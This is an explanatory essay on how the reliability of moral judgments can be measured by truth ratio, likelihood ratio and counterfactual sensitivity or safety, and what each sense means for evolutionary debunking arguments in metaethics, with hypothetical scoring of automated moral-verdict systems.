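# Testing whether moral judgments are reliable: share of truths, indication and counterfactual sensitivity

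## What it means to call a moral judgment reliable

A moral judgment is an answer to a moral question, for example that a lie was wrong, that a prison sentence was too harsh, or that breaking a promise to help a stranger is permissible. People make such judgments every day, and AI language models produce them when asked. Whether a moral judgment deserves trust depends partly on whether it is reliable. Over the past half century, philosophers of knowledge have developed more than one account of what reliability means.

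A source of judgments can be reliable in the sense that most of its judgments are true. A single judgment can be reliable in the sense that it is a good sign of the truth, so that someone who hears it has reason to become more confident, or in the sense that it would have been different had the truth been different. A good eyewitness is reliable in all three senses, so everyday speech rarely needs to distinguish them, but a source can be reliable in only the first. If a smoke alarm has a dead battery and the house never catches fire, the alarm's silence is always correct. But its silence is no evidence that the house is safe, and it would also be silent during a fire.

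The distinction matters for debunking arguments, which start from what leads people to hold a moral belief, such as their upbringing or the evolutionary history of their species, and conclude that the belief lacks justification. These arguments undermine the belief, meaning that they remove its support without offering evidence that it is false.

Reliability in any of these senses requires that moral judgments can be true or false. Some philosophers deny this and hold that "stealing is wrong" expresses an attitude, much as a groan does. If they are right, a test can still show whether someone's judgments are consistent or match those of a chosen group, but there is no share of truths to measure.

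### The share of truths

In a note published in 1931, after his death, Frank Ramsey proposed that knowledge is true belief that is certain and comes from a reliable process. Few philosophers developed the idea until the 1960s, and most later discussion starts from Goldman (1979), *What Is Justified Belief?* Goldman argued that the ways of forming beliefs that people ordinarily distrust, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, all lead to error much of the time, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. He concluded that the justification of a belief depends on the reliability of the process that causes it, and he took reliability, as a first approximation, to be the tendency of a process to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.

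The corresponding number is the truth ratio, which runs from 0 to 1:

truth ratio = true judgments ÷ all judgments the process produces

Goldman set no exact threshold for reliability, because the ordinary notion of justification has none. He held that a process that sometimes produces errors can still confer justification, so a justified belief can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) adds that the share of a process's beliefs that are true must presumably be well above 0.50.

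Goldman used "process" to mean a repeatable operation that turns inputs into beliefs. A single moral judgment is either right or wrong, so a truth ratio, such as 80 percent, can only belong to the type of process that produced it. If a doctor concludes that it would be wrong to tell a patient's employer about her illness, the ratio belongs to the doctor's way of reaching such conclusions. It is notoriously hard to decide how broadly to describe that way of judging.

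The word "tendency" is also ambiguous. It could refer to a process's actual record over the long run, or to what the process would produce in other realistic circumstances. Goldman left the choice open because people normally expect the two to agree. According to Steup's *Reliabilism* (2005), William Alston preferred the second reading, on which reliability is the truth ratio a process would have over an appropriate range of cases. The choice matters for moral judgment, because a village elder who has only settled quarrels over boundary walls may have a perfect record and still be very poor at judging questions of medical consent.

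Goldman required only conditional reliability of reasoning, because reasoning cannot be expected to produce truths from false premises. Enough of its outputs must be true when its inputs are true. This matters in ethics because moral verdicts usually rest on beliefs about the facts. Someone who wrongly believes that a patient agreed to an operation may reason without error and still reach the false verdict that the surgeon did nothing wrong. That verdict lowers the truth ratio of the whole process, from finding out the facts to giving the verdict, but it does not show that the moral reasoning was at fault.

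Many philosophers doubt that reliability and justification are as closely connected as Goldman thought. Laurence BonJour imagined a man, Norman, whose clairvoyance is perfectly reliable but who has no evidence for or against his having such a power. Norman comes to believe, through clairvoyance, that the President is in New York. The process that produced the belief has a high truth ratio, yet the belief seemed plainly unjustified to BonJour. Stewart Cohen and others described the opposite case, in which a demon feeds its victim false perceptions. Her beliefs are mostly false, but she has the same experiences as anyone else, and it seems harsh to call her unjustified. Neither case prevents anyone from measuring a truth ratio. The second is a problem for debunkers, however, because they need to infer that a belief lacks justification from the fact that its source is unreliable. If the intuition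 about the demon's victim is sound, she is a counterexample to that inference.

### A judgment as a sign, and its ground as a sign

In 1973, David Armstrong compared a belief to a thermometer reading. The laws of nature connect a good thermometer's reading to the temperature of the room. Similarly, Armstrong held, a true belief that does not rest on inference counts as knowledge if its properties guarantee, by natural law, that it is true. Later writers required less than a guarantee. According to Steup, Marshall Swain held that a belief is justified when it reliably indicates the truth, and understood indication in terms of objective probability.

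The measure that fits this idea is indicator reliability: how strongly a judgment, or whatever it rests on, raises the probability that its content is true. A truth ratio does not capture it, as the dead smoke alarm makes plain. The likelihood ratio comes much closer. For the verdict "wrong" it is

likelihood ratio = share of wrong acts that receive the verdict "wrong" ÷ share of permissible acts that receive it

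A listener multiplies her odds before hearing the verdict by the likelihood ratio to get the odds she should give afterwards. Suppose she thinks an act is 50 percent likely to be wrong, which is odds of 1 to 1. If a source with a likelihood ratio of 4 then says the act is wrong, her odds should rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves her odds unchanged.

The sign may be the judgment itself or its ground, that is, what the judgment rests on. *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* (Beddor 2026) defines indicator reliabilism to allow both. *What is justified credence?* (2017) states the view in terms of the ground alone. On this view, having a certain visual experience makes it likely that the belief based on it is true, while having a wish does not. An example from Goldman's paper shows the difference between judgment and ground, though he used it to compare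 processes. Jones believes that he has just seen a mountain goat. He may have glimpsed it far away or had a good look from 30 yards. The belief is the same in both cases, but the second ground is a much better sign that it is true.

Moral judgments work the same way. Suppose a hospital inspector usually reads the ward records before deciding whether a nurse has neglected a patient, and her verdicts of neglect are a good sign of neglect. Today she skips the records and bases her verdict on her dislike of the nurse. Anyone who knows only her history would be right to take today's verdict seriously, even though her dislike is no evidence of neglect.

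A ground can also be moderately strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weng Hong Tang applied the idea to degrees of confidence. On his view, a person's confidence in a claim is justified only if it rests on a ground that makes the claim about as probable as the person is confident. Someone who sees a vague silhouette that looks like a horse should perhaps be 60 percent confident that there is a horse, and certainty would be a mistake even if the horse is there.

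Nobody thinks a thermometer has beliefs about the temperature, but anyone with a second instrument can check how good its readings are. Similarly, a tester can score the moral answers of a language model, or any other system, and compare them across cases without settling whether the system has beliefs. Goldman wrote about processes that produce beliefs, but counting truths only requires outputs that can be true or false. A high score would not show whether the system's answers could be justified, as a person's beliefs can.

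### Would the judgment have been different?

Robert Nozick put the counterfactual sense of reliability into a conditional in 1981, as part of a theory of knowledge. Where S is a person and p is what she believes, the condition now known as sensitivity is:

if p were false, S would not believe that p

To test a belief that p for counterfactual sensitivity, one considers the situations where p is false that are most like the actual one, and asks whether the person would still believe p if she formed the belief in the same way. Becker and Black, introducing a collection of papers on the subject, describe the underlying idea as a capacity to discriminate. The person's method must enable her to distinguish the state of affairs in which p is true from those in which it is false. Fred Dretske had earlier placed a similar requirement on the reason for a belief, which he called conclusive if it would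 not have obtained unless p were true.

Suppose a reader learns from a trustworthy newspaper that a landlord evicted a tenant who had paid every month's rent, and she judges on that basis that the eviction was wrong. Her judgment is sensitive because, if the tenant had paid nothing for a year and the eviction had been permissible for that reason, the newspaper would have reported the missed payments and she would have judged differently. Her brother also judges correctly that the eviction was wrong, but his judgment isn't sensitive because he condemns every eviction he hears of.

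A belief can be very likely to be true even if the person would have held it for the same reasons had it been false. In the usual example, a lottery ticket holder believes that he will lose because his chance of losing is 99.99 percent. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* points out that he would have had the same reasons if he had been about to win. If 10,000 people each hold one ticket in a lottery with one winner, and all of them reason this way, 9,999 are right. Someone who judges an act wrong merely because nearly all acts of its kind are wrong is also likely to be right, but would have had the same reason if this act were an exception.

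Ernest Sosa proposed a different condition, which he called safety. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have held it, by the same method, and been wrong. Safety ("if S believed p, p would be true") differs from sensitivity ("if p were false, S would not believe p"), even though "if q, then p" and "if not p, then not q" are equivalent in ordinary logic, because that equivalence does not always hold for conditionals about what would have happened. Sensitivity depends on what the person believes in the closest situation in which p is false, however remote, whereas safety depends on whether p is true in the situations that could easily have come about and in which the person believes it.

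The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* recounts Sosa's example of a belief that is safe but not sensitive. A man drops a bag into the rubbish chute of his building, as he often does, and believes that it will fall to the basement. His belief is not sensitive, because he would still hold it if the bag were going to snag on the way. But it is safe, because the chute is in good order and a snag is a remote possibility. A moral judgment can also be safe without being sensitive. Suppose a woman judges that her neighbour did nothing wrong in taking in her parcel, since he has handed over every parcel for ten years. If he had decided this evening to steal it, she would think no worse of him until she found out, so her judgment is not sensitive. It is still safe, because his deciding to steal the parcel is a remote possibility.

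Philosophers disagree about how close a possibility of error must be to make a belief unsafe. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* counts the lottery belief as safe. John Greco objected that safety theorists seem to need a standard of truth in *most* nearby situations to count the belief about the rubbish bag as safe, but a standard of truth in *all* of them to count the lottery belief as unsafe. Duncan Pritchard replied that the stricter standard works for both cases, because the bag doesn't snag in any nearby situation if the chute is as Sosa describes it.

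Timothy Williamson raises a separate problem for sensitivity. Smith sees Jones, who is six foot ten, and believes that Jones is at least six feet tall. In the closest situation where this is false, Jones is just under six feet, and Smith, who judges height fairly well but not perfectly, might well still believe it. It would be odd to deny for that reason that Smith knows Jones is at least six feet tall. The same applies to moral judgments about matters of degree. Someone who correctly judges that ten years in prison is too much for stealing a bicycle might also call a sentence excessive when it is just within the limit of what is fair. Mistakes near the limit are a poor reason to distrust her judgment about a case so far beyond it.

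Sensitivity and safety both concern a particular judgment and what could have happened instead, whereas a truth ratio concerns a process across many cases. Epistemologists call the first kind of reliability local and the second global. In a well-known example, Henry drives through a district full of fake barn fronts, happens to look at the only real barn, and believes that it is a barn. Ordinary eyesight has an excellent truth ratio, but his belief could very easily have been false, because he could have looked at a fake one.

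### Three systems and a thousand cases

An example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose testers have short descriptions of 1,000 acts and know the correct verdict on each. Of these acts, 900 are wrong and 100 are permissible. The base rate of wrongness, the share of acts that are wrong, is therefore 0.90. Three systems answer "wrong" or "permissible" for each act.

| | System A | System B | System C |
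|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 900 wrong acts | 900 | 810 | 810 |
| Correct on the 100 permissible acts | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Likelihood ratio of "wrong" | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Verdicts that change in 100 edited cases | 0 | not tested | 5 |

System A answers "wrong" in every case. It is right 900 times out of 1,000, the best truth ratio of the three. But it calls all the permissible acts wrong as well as all the wrong ones, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and a listener who hears "wrong" learns nothing she didn't already know from the base rate. A also has no sensitivity, because it would still have answered "wrong" if any of the wrong acts had been permissible.

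System B makes ten more mistakes than A but is far more informative. It answers "wrong" for 810 of the 900 wrong acts (0.90) and 20 of the 100 permissible ones (0.20), so it is 4.5 times as likely to give that answer when an act is wrong as when it is permissible. The answer "wrong" therefore raises the odds that an act is wrong from 9:1 to 40.5:1, a probability of about 98 percent. B answers "permissible" for 80 of the 100 permissible acts and 90 of the 900 wrong ones. That answer raises the probability that an act is permissible from 10 percent to 47 percent, still slightly below 50 percent.

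A has the higher truth ratio only because of the mix of cases. If 500 acts were wrong and 500 permissible, and A and B judged each kind as they did before, A's truth ratio would drop to 0.50 and B's only to 0.85. A's likelihood ratio would stay at 1 and B's at 4.5.

System C has the same table of scores as B, but it answers "wrong" whenever a description contains the word "secretly". In this collection, the word happens to occur in 810 of the descriptions of wrong acts and in 20 of the others. The testers take 100 cases that C answered correctly and edit the decisive fact in each so that the correct verdict reverses. In one case, a clerk secretly copies a client's file to sell it. In the edited version, the clerk secretly copies the file because the client has asked him for a private backup. C changes its verdict in the 5 cases where the edit happened to add or remove the word, and repeats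 its original answer, which is now false, in the other 95.

Nobody could have predicted this from the scores, since B's are identical. For the same reason, B's scores don't prove that B would do any better on the edited cases, so B would have to be tested on them.

Safety gives yet another ranking, and a surprisingly lenient one. Suppose one of the 900 wrong acts is a savage beating of a stranger for amusement. No small change in the circumstances would have made it permissible, so A's answer "wrong" could not easily have been false. The answer therefore counts as safe, even though A ignores the case entirely. Kelly Becker has similarly objected that a safe belief can come from an unreliable process and be true by luck. Sosa seems to have seen this problem, because he added that a safe belief must rest on a reliable indication.

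The measures also differ on what would discredit a verdict. In *Debunking Debunking*, Bourget and Mendelovici propose a probabilistic test, under which a person's justification for a belief is debunked when she learns that it is no more likely to hold if the belief is true than if it is false. That is a likelihood ratio of 1, so someone whose only reason for thinking an act wrong was A's answer would lose that reason on learning how A works. Someone who relied on C would keep that reason, at least for cases from the same collection, because the word "secretly" is 4.5 times as common there among wrong acts as among permissible ones. On sensitivity, however, C fails almost as badly as A.

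## Which kind of reliability debunking arguments attack

Suppose someone believes that sunlight is extremely dangerous, and then learns that she has caught a virus that makes all its hosts believe this. She has learned nothing new about sunlight, but she has lost her reason for the belief. The example comes from *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"*, a study of how scientific explanations affect belief. People who try to debunk morality think that evolution, or upbringing, resembles the virus in one important respect. Their arguments share a form:

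1. Causal premise: certain causes, such as natural selection, explain why people hold their moral beliefs.
2. Linking premise: beliefs with those causes are unreliable.
3. Conclusion: people who learn this are no longer justified in holding their moral beliefs.

"Unreliable" can mean three things in a debunking argument, and each meaning gives a different linking premise. The same facts about evolution may support one of these premises and not another.

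Most of these arguments target moral realism, the view that some moral truths hold independently of what anyone thinks or feels. If moral truths depended on human attitudes, it would be unsurprising if evolved attitudes matched them. Some debunkers therefore argue that realism leads to scepticism, and treat this as a reason to reject realism rather than to accept scepticism.

### Street's coincidence

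In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argued that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Creatures that saw danger as a reason to do something, or that attacked their own offspring, left few descendants. This would explain why people in very different cultures judge that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that a favour is a reason to return it, and that deliberate harm is a reason to shun or punish whoever did it. The opposite judgments are logically possible, but hardly anyone makes them.

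Street thought that people inherit simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, rather than finished moral judgments. Chimpanzees seem to share some of these tendencies, which in humans are then shaped by culture and reflection. But if the tendencies had been very different, the judgments would have been too. Had humans evolved more like lions, men might often have felt that the situation called for killing another man's children. Street admitted that the evolutionary story is partly speculative, and made her argument conditional on it.

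She then asked realists whether these selective pressures bear any relation to the moral truth. If realists say no, she argued, forming values under those pressures is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The boat could reach Bermuda only by luck, and most human values probably don't match the moral truth. A realist might object that people have corrected their values by reflection. Street answered that people can only assess some of their values in the light of others, so if selection has distorted all of them, it has also distorted the ones used to make corrections.

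Realists who say there is a relation have to say what it is. The obvious proposal is that ancestors who grasped moral truths survived better because they grasped them. Street called this the tracking account and treated it as a scientific hypothesis with a rival. On the rival account, judging that favours should be returned helped our ancestors because it led them to return favours, much as a reflex makes us pull a hand off a hot surface. The judgment would have had that effect whether or not it was true. Street thought the rival account was clearer and more informative. She also thought it was simpler, because it doesn't require independent moral truths.

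Her sceptical conclusion, that most evaluative judgments are off track, is a claim about the truth ratio. She reaches it by assuming that if selection had nothing to do with moral truth, most of the resulting judgments could be true only by a huge coincidence. The size of the coincidence depends on assumptions that do not come from biology. Suppose selection settled people's answers to 20 yes-or-no moral questions without regard to the truth, so that each answer had an even chance of being right. If the answers are independent, the chance that at least 16 are right is about 0.6 percent. But if all 20 follow from a single principle, such as that suffering is bad, they are right or wrong together, and the chance is 50 percent.

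Even the 50 percent is questionable. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, distinguish two things Street might mean by probability. If she means objective chance, realists can reply that a basic moral truth could not have been otherwise and so has a probability of 1. Debunkers themselves often say that evolution was bound to give people certain moral beliefs, so the probability that people hold those beliefs may also be close to 1. The probability that people hold them and that they are true would then be close to 1 too. If she means how probable the beliefs are given the evidence, whether evolution lowers that probability is what the two sides dispute.

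The calculation of objective chance won't reassure anyone who is already worried, because it assumes from the start that a moral belief is true. Probability given the evidence seems closer to what Street had in mind. But someone who sets aside all her moral beliefs to ask how likely selection was to produce true ones has no idea which are true, and so no basis for saying that selection missed the truth. Similarly, a sailor who doesn't know where Bermuda is can't say that the wind is blowing the wrong way. Street can answer that the sea is vast and Bermuda small, but that treats every logically possible set of values as equally likely to be true, and nothing in evolutionary biology supports doing so. Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, also challenges debunkers on what counts as evidence of error. On one side of the dilemma she presents, people have no reason to worry about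 their moral beliefs.

### Joyce's two worlds

In a passage from 2001 that Clarke-Doane and Baras quote, Richard Joyce compared two possibilities. In one, there are real moral requirements that bind people whatever they happen to want. In the other there are none, and nothing makes moral talk true. Natural selection, Joyce argued, would make people disposed to the same moral judgments in both. This is a claim about indicator reliability:

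likelihood ratio = probability of people's moral beliefs if there are moral requirements ÷ probability of the same beliefs if there are none = 1

If Joyce is right, people's moral beliefs are no evidence that moral requirements exist. By Bourget and Mendelovici's probabilistic test, learning this would debunk the beliefs.

The argument depends on which alternatives one compares. Suppose people judge that an employer wronged his workers by withholding their wages. One could compare how likely people are to make this judgment if he did wrong with how likely they are to make it if he didn't, say because he had already paid the workers. Nothing in the evolutionary story suggests that these two probabilities are equal (a ratio of 1). If selection favoured returning favours and punishing cheats, people should be fairly good at noticing cheats. Assuming that cheating workers is wrong, their judgment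 is then a good sign that the employer did wrong.

Joyce instead compared a world in which morality as a whole is real with one in which it is an illusion. Clarke-Doane and Baras object that this comparison would discredit far too much. As Nozick had pointed out, people would still have believed that they have hands if there had been no physical objects and they had merely had the right experiences. Ordinary perception therefore also has a likelihood ratio of about 1 when the alternative is a complete illusion, and nobody gives up believing in hands for that reason.

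A debunker can reply that the best explanation of why people believe they have hands mentions hands, whereas selection explains moral beliefs without mentioning moral truths. Joyce wrote in 2008 that a confirmed explanation of moral beliefs that nowhere presupposes their truth would cancel any benefit of the doubt they had enjoyed. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument. The likelihood ratio is the same for hands and for morals, so the argument must now rest on the absence of moral truths from the explanation. The ratio also can't be used for basic moral principles if, as realists usually hold, they could not have been false, because nobody can then say how likely people would be to believe them if they were false.

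### Believing it anyway

By 2016 Joyce was describing moral judgments as the output of a process that does not track the truth, and by tracking he meant sensitivity to the facts. *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"* follows Guy Kahane in giving a similar argument, which says that people should abandon a belief if they learn that the process that explains it would have produced it whether or not it was true.

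For most everyday moral judgments, it is false that people would have made them even if the judgments had been false. Clarke-Doane and Baras give the example of the belief that Hitler was wicked. If he had not been wicked, he would have done and wanted quite different things, and people would have thought differently of him. This only requires people to notice the facts on which wickedness depends, such as who killed whom and why, so natural selection need not have made them sensitive to wickedness as such. The defence assumes that people are roughly right about what makes someone wicked, which a debunker will not want to concede.

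Even if moral beliefs are insensitive, meaning that we would still hold them if they were false, this may not undermine them. Roger White and Tomas Bogardus both objected that if insensitivity undermines beliefs, we will have to be sceptical about far more than morality. *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments* (Korman and Locke 2020) gives an example from Jonathan Vogel. A woman sees that Omar has new shoes and infers that she is not mistaken in believing that he does. If she had been mistaken, she would still have thought that she wasn't, so the inferred belief is insensitive. But she obviously knows that she is not mistaken, and she has no reason to give up this belief when a philosopher points out that it is insensitive.

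The same problem affects nearly everything a person believes about her own reliability. Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, consider someone who believes that she has hands and that this belief is sensitive. In the closest situation where her belief about her hands is not sensitive, her eyesight would still seem fine to her. She would still think the belief sensitive, so that second belief is itself insensitive. If insensitivity were enough to undermine a belief, she would have to give up her belief that she can tell whether she has hands.

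A debunker could say that insensitivity only undermines a belief when the facts also play no part in explaining it. Korman and Locke answer that the missing explanation would then undermine the belief, just as it did when Joyce's argument had to distinguish moral beliefs from beliefs about hands. Bogardus, in *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, concluded that most of the principles that might link evolution to moral scepticism are false. The one argument he did not reject, which he called the Argument from Symmetry, threatens only naturalists in his view. They would have to abandon moral realism, give up naturalism, or accept a kind of rationalism that fits badly with naturalism.

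### Third factors

Some realists accept that moral facts do not cause moral beliefs, and deny that this makes a match between them a coincidence. David Enoch and Erik Wielenberg are the best-known defenders of this reply. They hold that some third factor connects the beliefs with the truths. Korman and Locke set out an argument close to Enoch's for the belief that it is good to feed one's children:

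1. Survival is good, other things being equal, and feeding children helps them survive. So feeding them is good, and this could not easily have been otherwise.
2. Believing that it is good to feed one's children moves parents to do it, so selection favours the belief. People could not easily have believed the opposite.
3. So people could not easily have been wrong about whether it is good to feed one's children.

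The fact that food keeps children alive explains both why feeding them is good and why parents think it is. Wielenberg gave a similar account of beliefs about rights.

Critics object that this reply assumes what is in doubt, since "survival is good" is one of the beliefs the debunker questions. Korman and Locke reject this objection, although they also reject the third-factor reply. If nobody could rely on a belief that an opponent disputes, a single sceptic who disputed everything would leave nobody entitled to believe anything. People also cannot be required to have independent evidence for every source before they trust it, because that evidence would come from another source, which would need evidence too. People rely on memory, for example, without first checking it independently. A ban on using a source's outputs to argue for its reliability would lead to scepticism about perception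 as well as morality.

Still, Korman and Locke remark that philosophers usually offer this reasoning to explain why moral beliefs are reliable, rather than how people are justified in thinking them reliable. Street imagined humans who had evolved more like social insects and cared about little except the community. Such creatures could reason that whatever serves the community is good, that selection made them believe so, and that they therefore could not easily have been wrong. Humans can reason the same way about the survival of their own children. Where the two groups disagree, at least one is mistaken, yet each can explain its own reliability to its own satisfaction.

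A third-factor account therefore shows how moral beliefs could be reliable if its moral premise is true, but it gives no further reason to believe that premise. The account answers Street's charge that realists must treat true moral beliefs as a fluke, but it would not help someone who had already lost her justification for believing that survival is good. Its force against debunking arguments depends heavily on whether she loses that justification by admitting that moral facts do not explain moral beliefs.

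### Modal Security

Clarke-Doane and Baras defend a principle that would settle this in the realist's favour. They call it Modal Security:

if evidence undermines a belief, it gives reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe

The principle does not apply to evidence that a belief is false, which defeats the belief more directly. It fits some standard examples of undermining. If a man learns that he has taken a pill that unpredictably makes people believe either a certain claim or its opposite, he has reason to think he could easily have believed the opposite, so his belief looks unsafe. If a woman learns that she tends to overrate herself, she has reason to think she would believe she was a good driver even if she were a bad one, so her belief looks insensitive.

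They also adopt Timothy Williamson's stricter notion of safety, which requires that the person not be at risk of error about similar questions either. Someone who works out tips by a bad rule may happen to get the right answer for 20 percent of $9.98. She could not easily have got that answer wrong, because the rule always gives it, but her belief is still unsafe because the rule gives wrong answers to similar sums.

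Modal Security would block debunking arguments. Debunkers do not claim that evolution is evidence that any particular moral belief is false, such as the belief that slavery is wrong. If people's moral beliefs are true, they could easily have been false only if the moral truths could easily have been different or people could easily have believed something else. Learning that moral truths play no part in explaining moral beliefs gives no reason to think either. Everyday moral judgments are sensitive for the reason given in Hitler's case. Basic principles are automatically sensitive on the usual account of counterfactuals, because "if suffering were not bad" describes nothing possible. The evolutionary explanation therefore gives no reason to doubt that moral beliefs are safe or sensitive, so by Modal Security it does not undermine them.

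Other evidence might still do so. Clarke-Doane and Baras grant that if the causes of people's moral beliefs could easily have been different, there is reason to think the beliefs could have been too. Matthew Braddock, Andreas Mogensen and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued along these lines in 2012. They said that selection between cultural groups has produced divergent moral systems that solve the same problem of getting societies to function, and that the same type of process may easily produce such divergence again. This claim differs from Street's and better suits a debunker who accepts Modal Security.

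### Does the principle hold?

Korman and Locke argue that no version of Modal Security is both plausible and strong enough to stop the debunker. On a weak reading of the principle, people have reason to doubt that a belief is safe if they lose their justification for thinking it is. For example, if a man believes that promises create obligations and is asked why he thinks this belief is safe, he will say that promises create obligations in every situation much like the actual one, and that he could not easily have thought otherwise. But the first of these claims is itself a moral belief. If evolution undermines his moral beliefs, it also undermines his reason for thinking them safe, which Korman and Locke describe by saying that "defeat trickles up". The debunker has then met the principle's requirement.

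A stronger reading, on which undermining evidence must give positive reason to think that the belief is unsafe or insensitive, would block debunking arguments but gets simple cases wrong. Wanda believes that worms are insects because Abe told her, and she trusts Abe only because Ben vouched for him. Then Cas, whom she has every reason to trust, tells her that Ben is unreliable. Wanda now has no reason to think Abe either reliable or unreliable, and she should plainly stop believing what he said about worms.

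Clarke-Doane and Baras had discussed a case like this and amended their principle to allow for it. In the amended version, evidence can also undermine a belief by undermining the further belief that the first one is safe and sensitive. Korman and Locke reply that the amended principle no longer blocks the debunking argument, because evidence undermines beliefs in this way when defeat trickles up. They find that each of several other versions faces counterexamples, conflicts with the reasons for having such a principle, or also fails to block the argument.

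This is a good argument against using Modal Security to refute debunkers. But it does not show that the debunkers are right, because it assumes that evolution undermines some moral belief and then traces what else is undermined as a result. How evolution undermines the first belief still needs explaining.

Klenk (2022), in *Debunking, Epistemic Achievement, and Undermining Defeat*, offers an explanation based on the view that knowledge is an achievement, so that a person knows something only if her getting it right owes enough to her own cognitive abilities. His example is a princess who believes everything in a certain green book because she loves the colour green. Her father has decreed that the book may contain only mathematical truths, and his mathematicians never make mistakes. He can also predict which book she will like. Her beliefs are safe and sensitive, but she deserves no credit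 for their truth, so Klenk denies that they are knowledge. He holds that people who learn that one of their beliefs is not knowledge should give it up. Moral beliefs might fail to be knowledge in the same way if evolution, rather than any ability of ours, guaranteed their truth. Klenk leaves open whether evolution does show that moral beliefs are not knowledge, and claims only to have removed an obstacle for the debunker.

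Defenders of Modal Security can reply that someone who learns that she doesn't know something need only stop claiming to know it. Klenk thinks this would leave her in the irrational position of believing "p, but I do not know whether p". Yet a lottery ticket holder can reasonably be very confident that he will lose while granting that he does not know it.

The princess is also a doubtful example of undermining, because whether she keeps her justification depends on how much she learns. If she learns the whole story, including her father's decree, she gains an excellent reason to trust the book. If she learns only that she trusts it for its colour, she has reason to doubt that her beliefs are safe, since books of a pleasing colour are full of mistakes. She doesn't lose her justification in either case without also having a reason to doubt safety.

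### The missing explanation

Joyce's argument and the sensitivity argument both ultimately rely on the claim that moral facts do not explain moral beliefs. Explanationists think that debunkers should have started with that claim. In *Debunking Arguments in Metaethics and Metaphysics*, Korman gives the simplest version of such an argument, which has no premise about reliability. Its premises are that moral facts neither explain people's moral reactions nor result from them, and that if this is so, people are not justified in keeping their moral beliefs.

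Korman and Locke support the view with cases in which someone can argue that his belief is safe but clearly ought to drop it. In one case, Jack sees a streak in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible. He believes that a proton caused it because some Martians told him that protons cause such streaks. He then learns that the Martians had done no physics and said "proton" because a deep law of their psychology makes them like the sound of the word. Jack could reason that protons cause such streaks as a matter of natural law, and that the Martians could not easily have told him anything else, so he could not easily have been wrong. This reasoning should not reassure him, because he has accepted that his belief has nothing to do with what causes the streaks. Korman and Locke think that is enough to undermine the belief.

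Clarke-Doane and Baras have a reply to cases of this kind. They describe a man who relies on a computer to tell him which numbers are prime. He learns that it was stuck on "prime" for the last ten numbers, all of which happened to be prime. Those numbers could not have failed to be prime, and the stuck machine could not easily have given another answer. But he could easily have entered a number that was not prime, and the machine would have given the same answer. His beliefs are therefore unsafe in the sense that covers similar questions. One can say much the same of Jack, because believing informants who choose words for their sound would easily lead him into error about other questions in physics.

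This reply is fair, but a debunker can now describe moral judgment as trusting whatever feelings helped one's ancestors to reproduce, and say that this method is no safer than Jack's. Clarke-Doane and Baras admit that moral beliefs will always count as unsafe under some description of the method. They add that moral beliefs, if true, will always count as safe under another, and that the lack of an explanatory link gives no reason for doubt under either description. Neither side can win the argument about safety without an agreed way to describe the method.

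They also suggest why explanationism is attractive. If a man learns that the water in his glass plays no part in explaining why he believes it is there, perhaps because he is hallucinating, he should give up the belief. But beliefs about water that don't depend on water are nearly always unreliable, and we may be troubled only by that unreliability. An explanatory connection to the truth doesn't guarantee reliability. A logical truth follows from every explanation, including the explanation of why someone believes it, but she may believe it because she trusted an authority who tossed a coin.

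Explanationists also have difficulty stating their rule exactly. A woman who sees a fire in the hearth is justified in believing that smoke is coming out of the chimney, although neither the smoke nor her belief explains the other. Korman and Locke suggest that it is enough if facts about the same subject help explain the belief, as past observations of smoking chimneys do here. They concede that they still need to explain what a belief's subject is. The belief that the sun will set in the west seems to be partly about the future, and no future fact explains it.

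A rule that accepted a common cause of the belief and the fact would give the right result in the chimney case and would also allow third-factor replies, but it fails in a variant of Jack's case. Jack hears from a good source that someone has fired a proton through the chamber, and infers from what the Martians told him that there is a streak in it. The proton explains both the streak and his belief, but he still ought not to hold that belief. Klenk objects more generally that explanatory requirements of this sort would imply that realists' moral beliefs were never justified, so there would be no justification that evolution could undermine.

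Explanationism accounts for Jack more naturally than its rivals do, and this seems to outweigh its lack of an exact rule. It also leads to a more limited conclusion than moral scepticism. Korman and Locke conclude that realists must claim that moral facts help to explain moral beliefs, not that debunking succeeds. Realists might defend this claim by saying that moral facts are identical with certain natural facts, that God arranged for people to recognize them, or that reason can grasp them directly.

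### What test results could do

Suppose testers score the verdicts of a group of people, or of a language model, against an answer key, a list of verdicts that they treat as correct. A high score would do little to answer Street, because the people who wrote the key share everyone else's evolutionary history. She would say that the testers were using contaminated tools. A low score could help a debunker with narrower aims. If both sides accept the key, the debunker can use the score to show that a particular way of judging is unreliable, without needing a theory of where human values came from.

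Measured likelihood ratios cannot confirm or refute Joyce's claim about morality as a whole, because no set of test cases includes a world without moral requirements. They can, however, discredit a particular ground for moral judgments. If people felt disgust as often at permissible acts as at wrong ones, disgust alone would be no reason to condemn an act.

Editing the decisive fact in a case, as with System C, gives direct evidence about the claim that someone would have made a judgment even if it were false. But the example of Omar's shoes shows that an unchanged verdict need not undermine anything by itself. It undermines the judgment when it reveals a bad method, such as C's reliance on the word "secretly". Such edits cannot test basic moral principles, because they change the facts of the case but not the principles.

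Experiments that change only the wording of a case should also matter to anyone who accepts Modal Security. If a person's verdict reverses, they could easily have given the opposite answer on the same facts, and one of the two answers must be false. The reversal is a reason to doubt that the judgment is safe, even if testers don't know which answer is correct. Sinnott-Armstrong uses findings of this sort to argue against trusting unconfirmed moral intuitions.

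An explanationist wants to know why the verdicts are correct when they are, and no score can explain that. An experiment that changes the facts of a case can supply part of the explanation by showing that those facts influence the verdict. If wrongness consists in facts of that kind, such as the suffering an act causes, then the moral facts influence the verdict too, but an experiment can't decide whether wrongness consists in such facts.

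## Choosing the process and the cases to test

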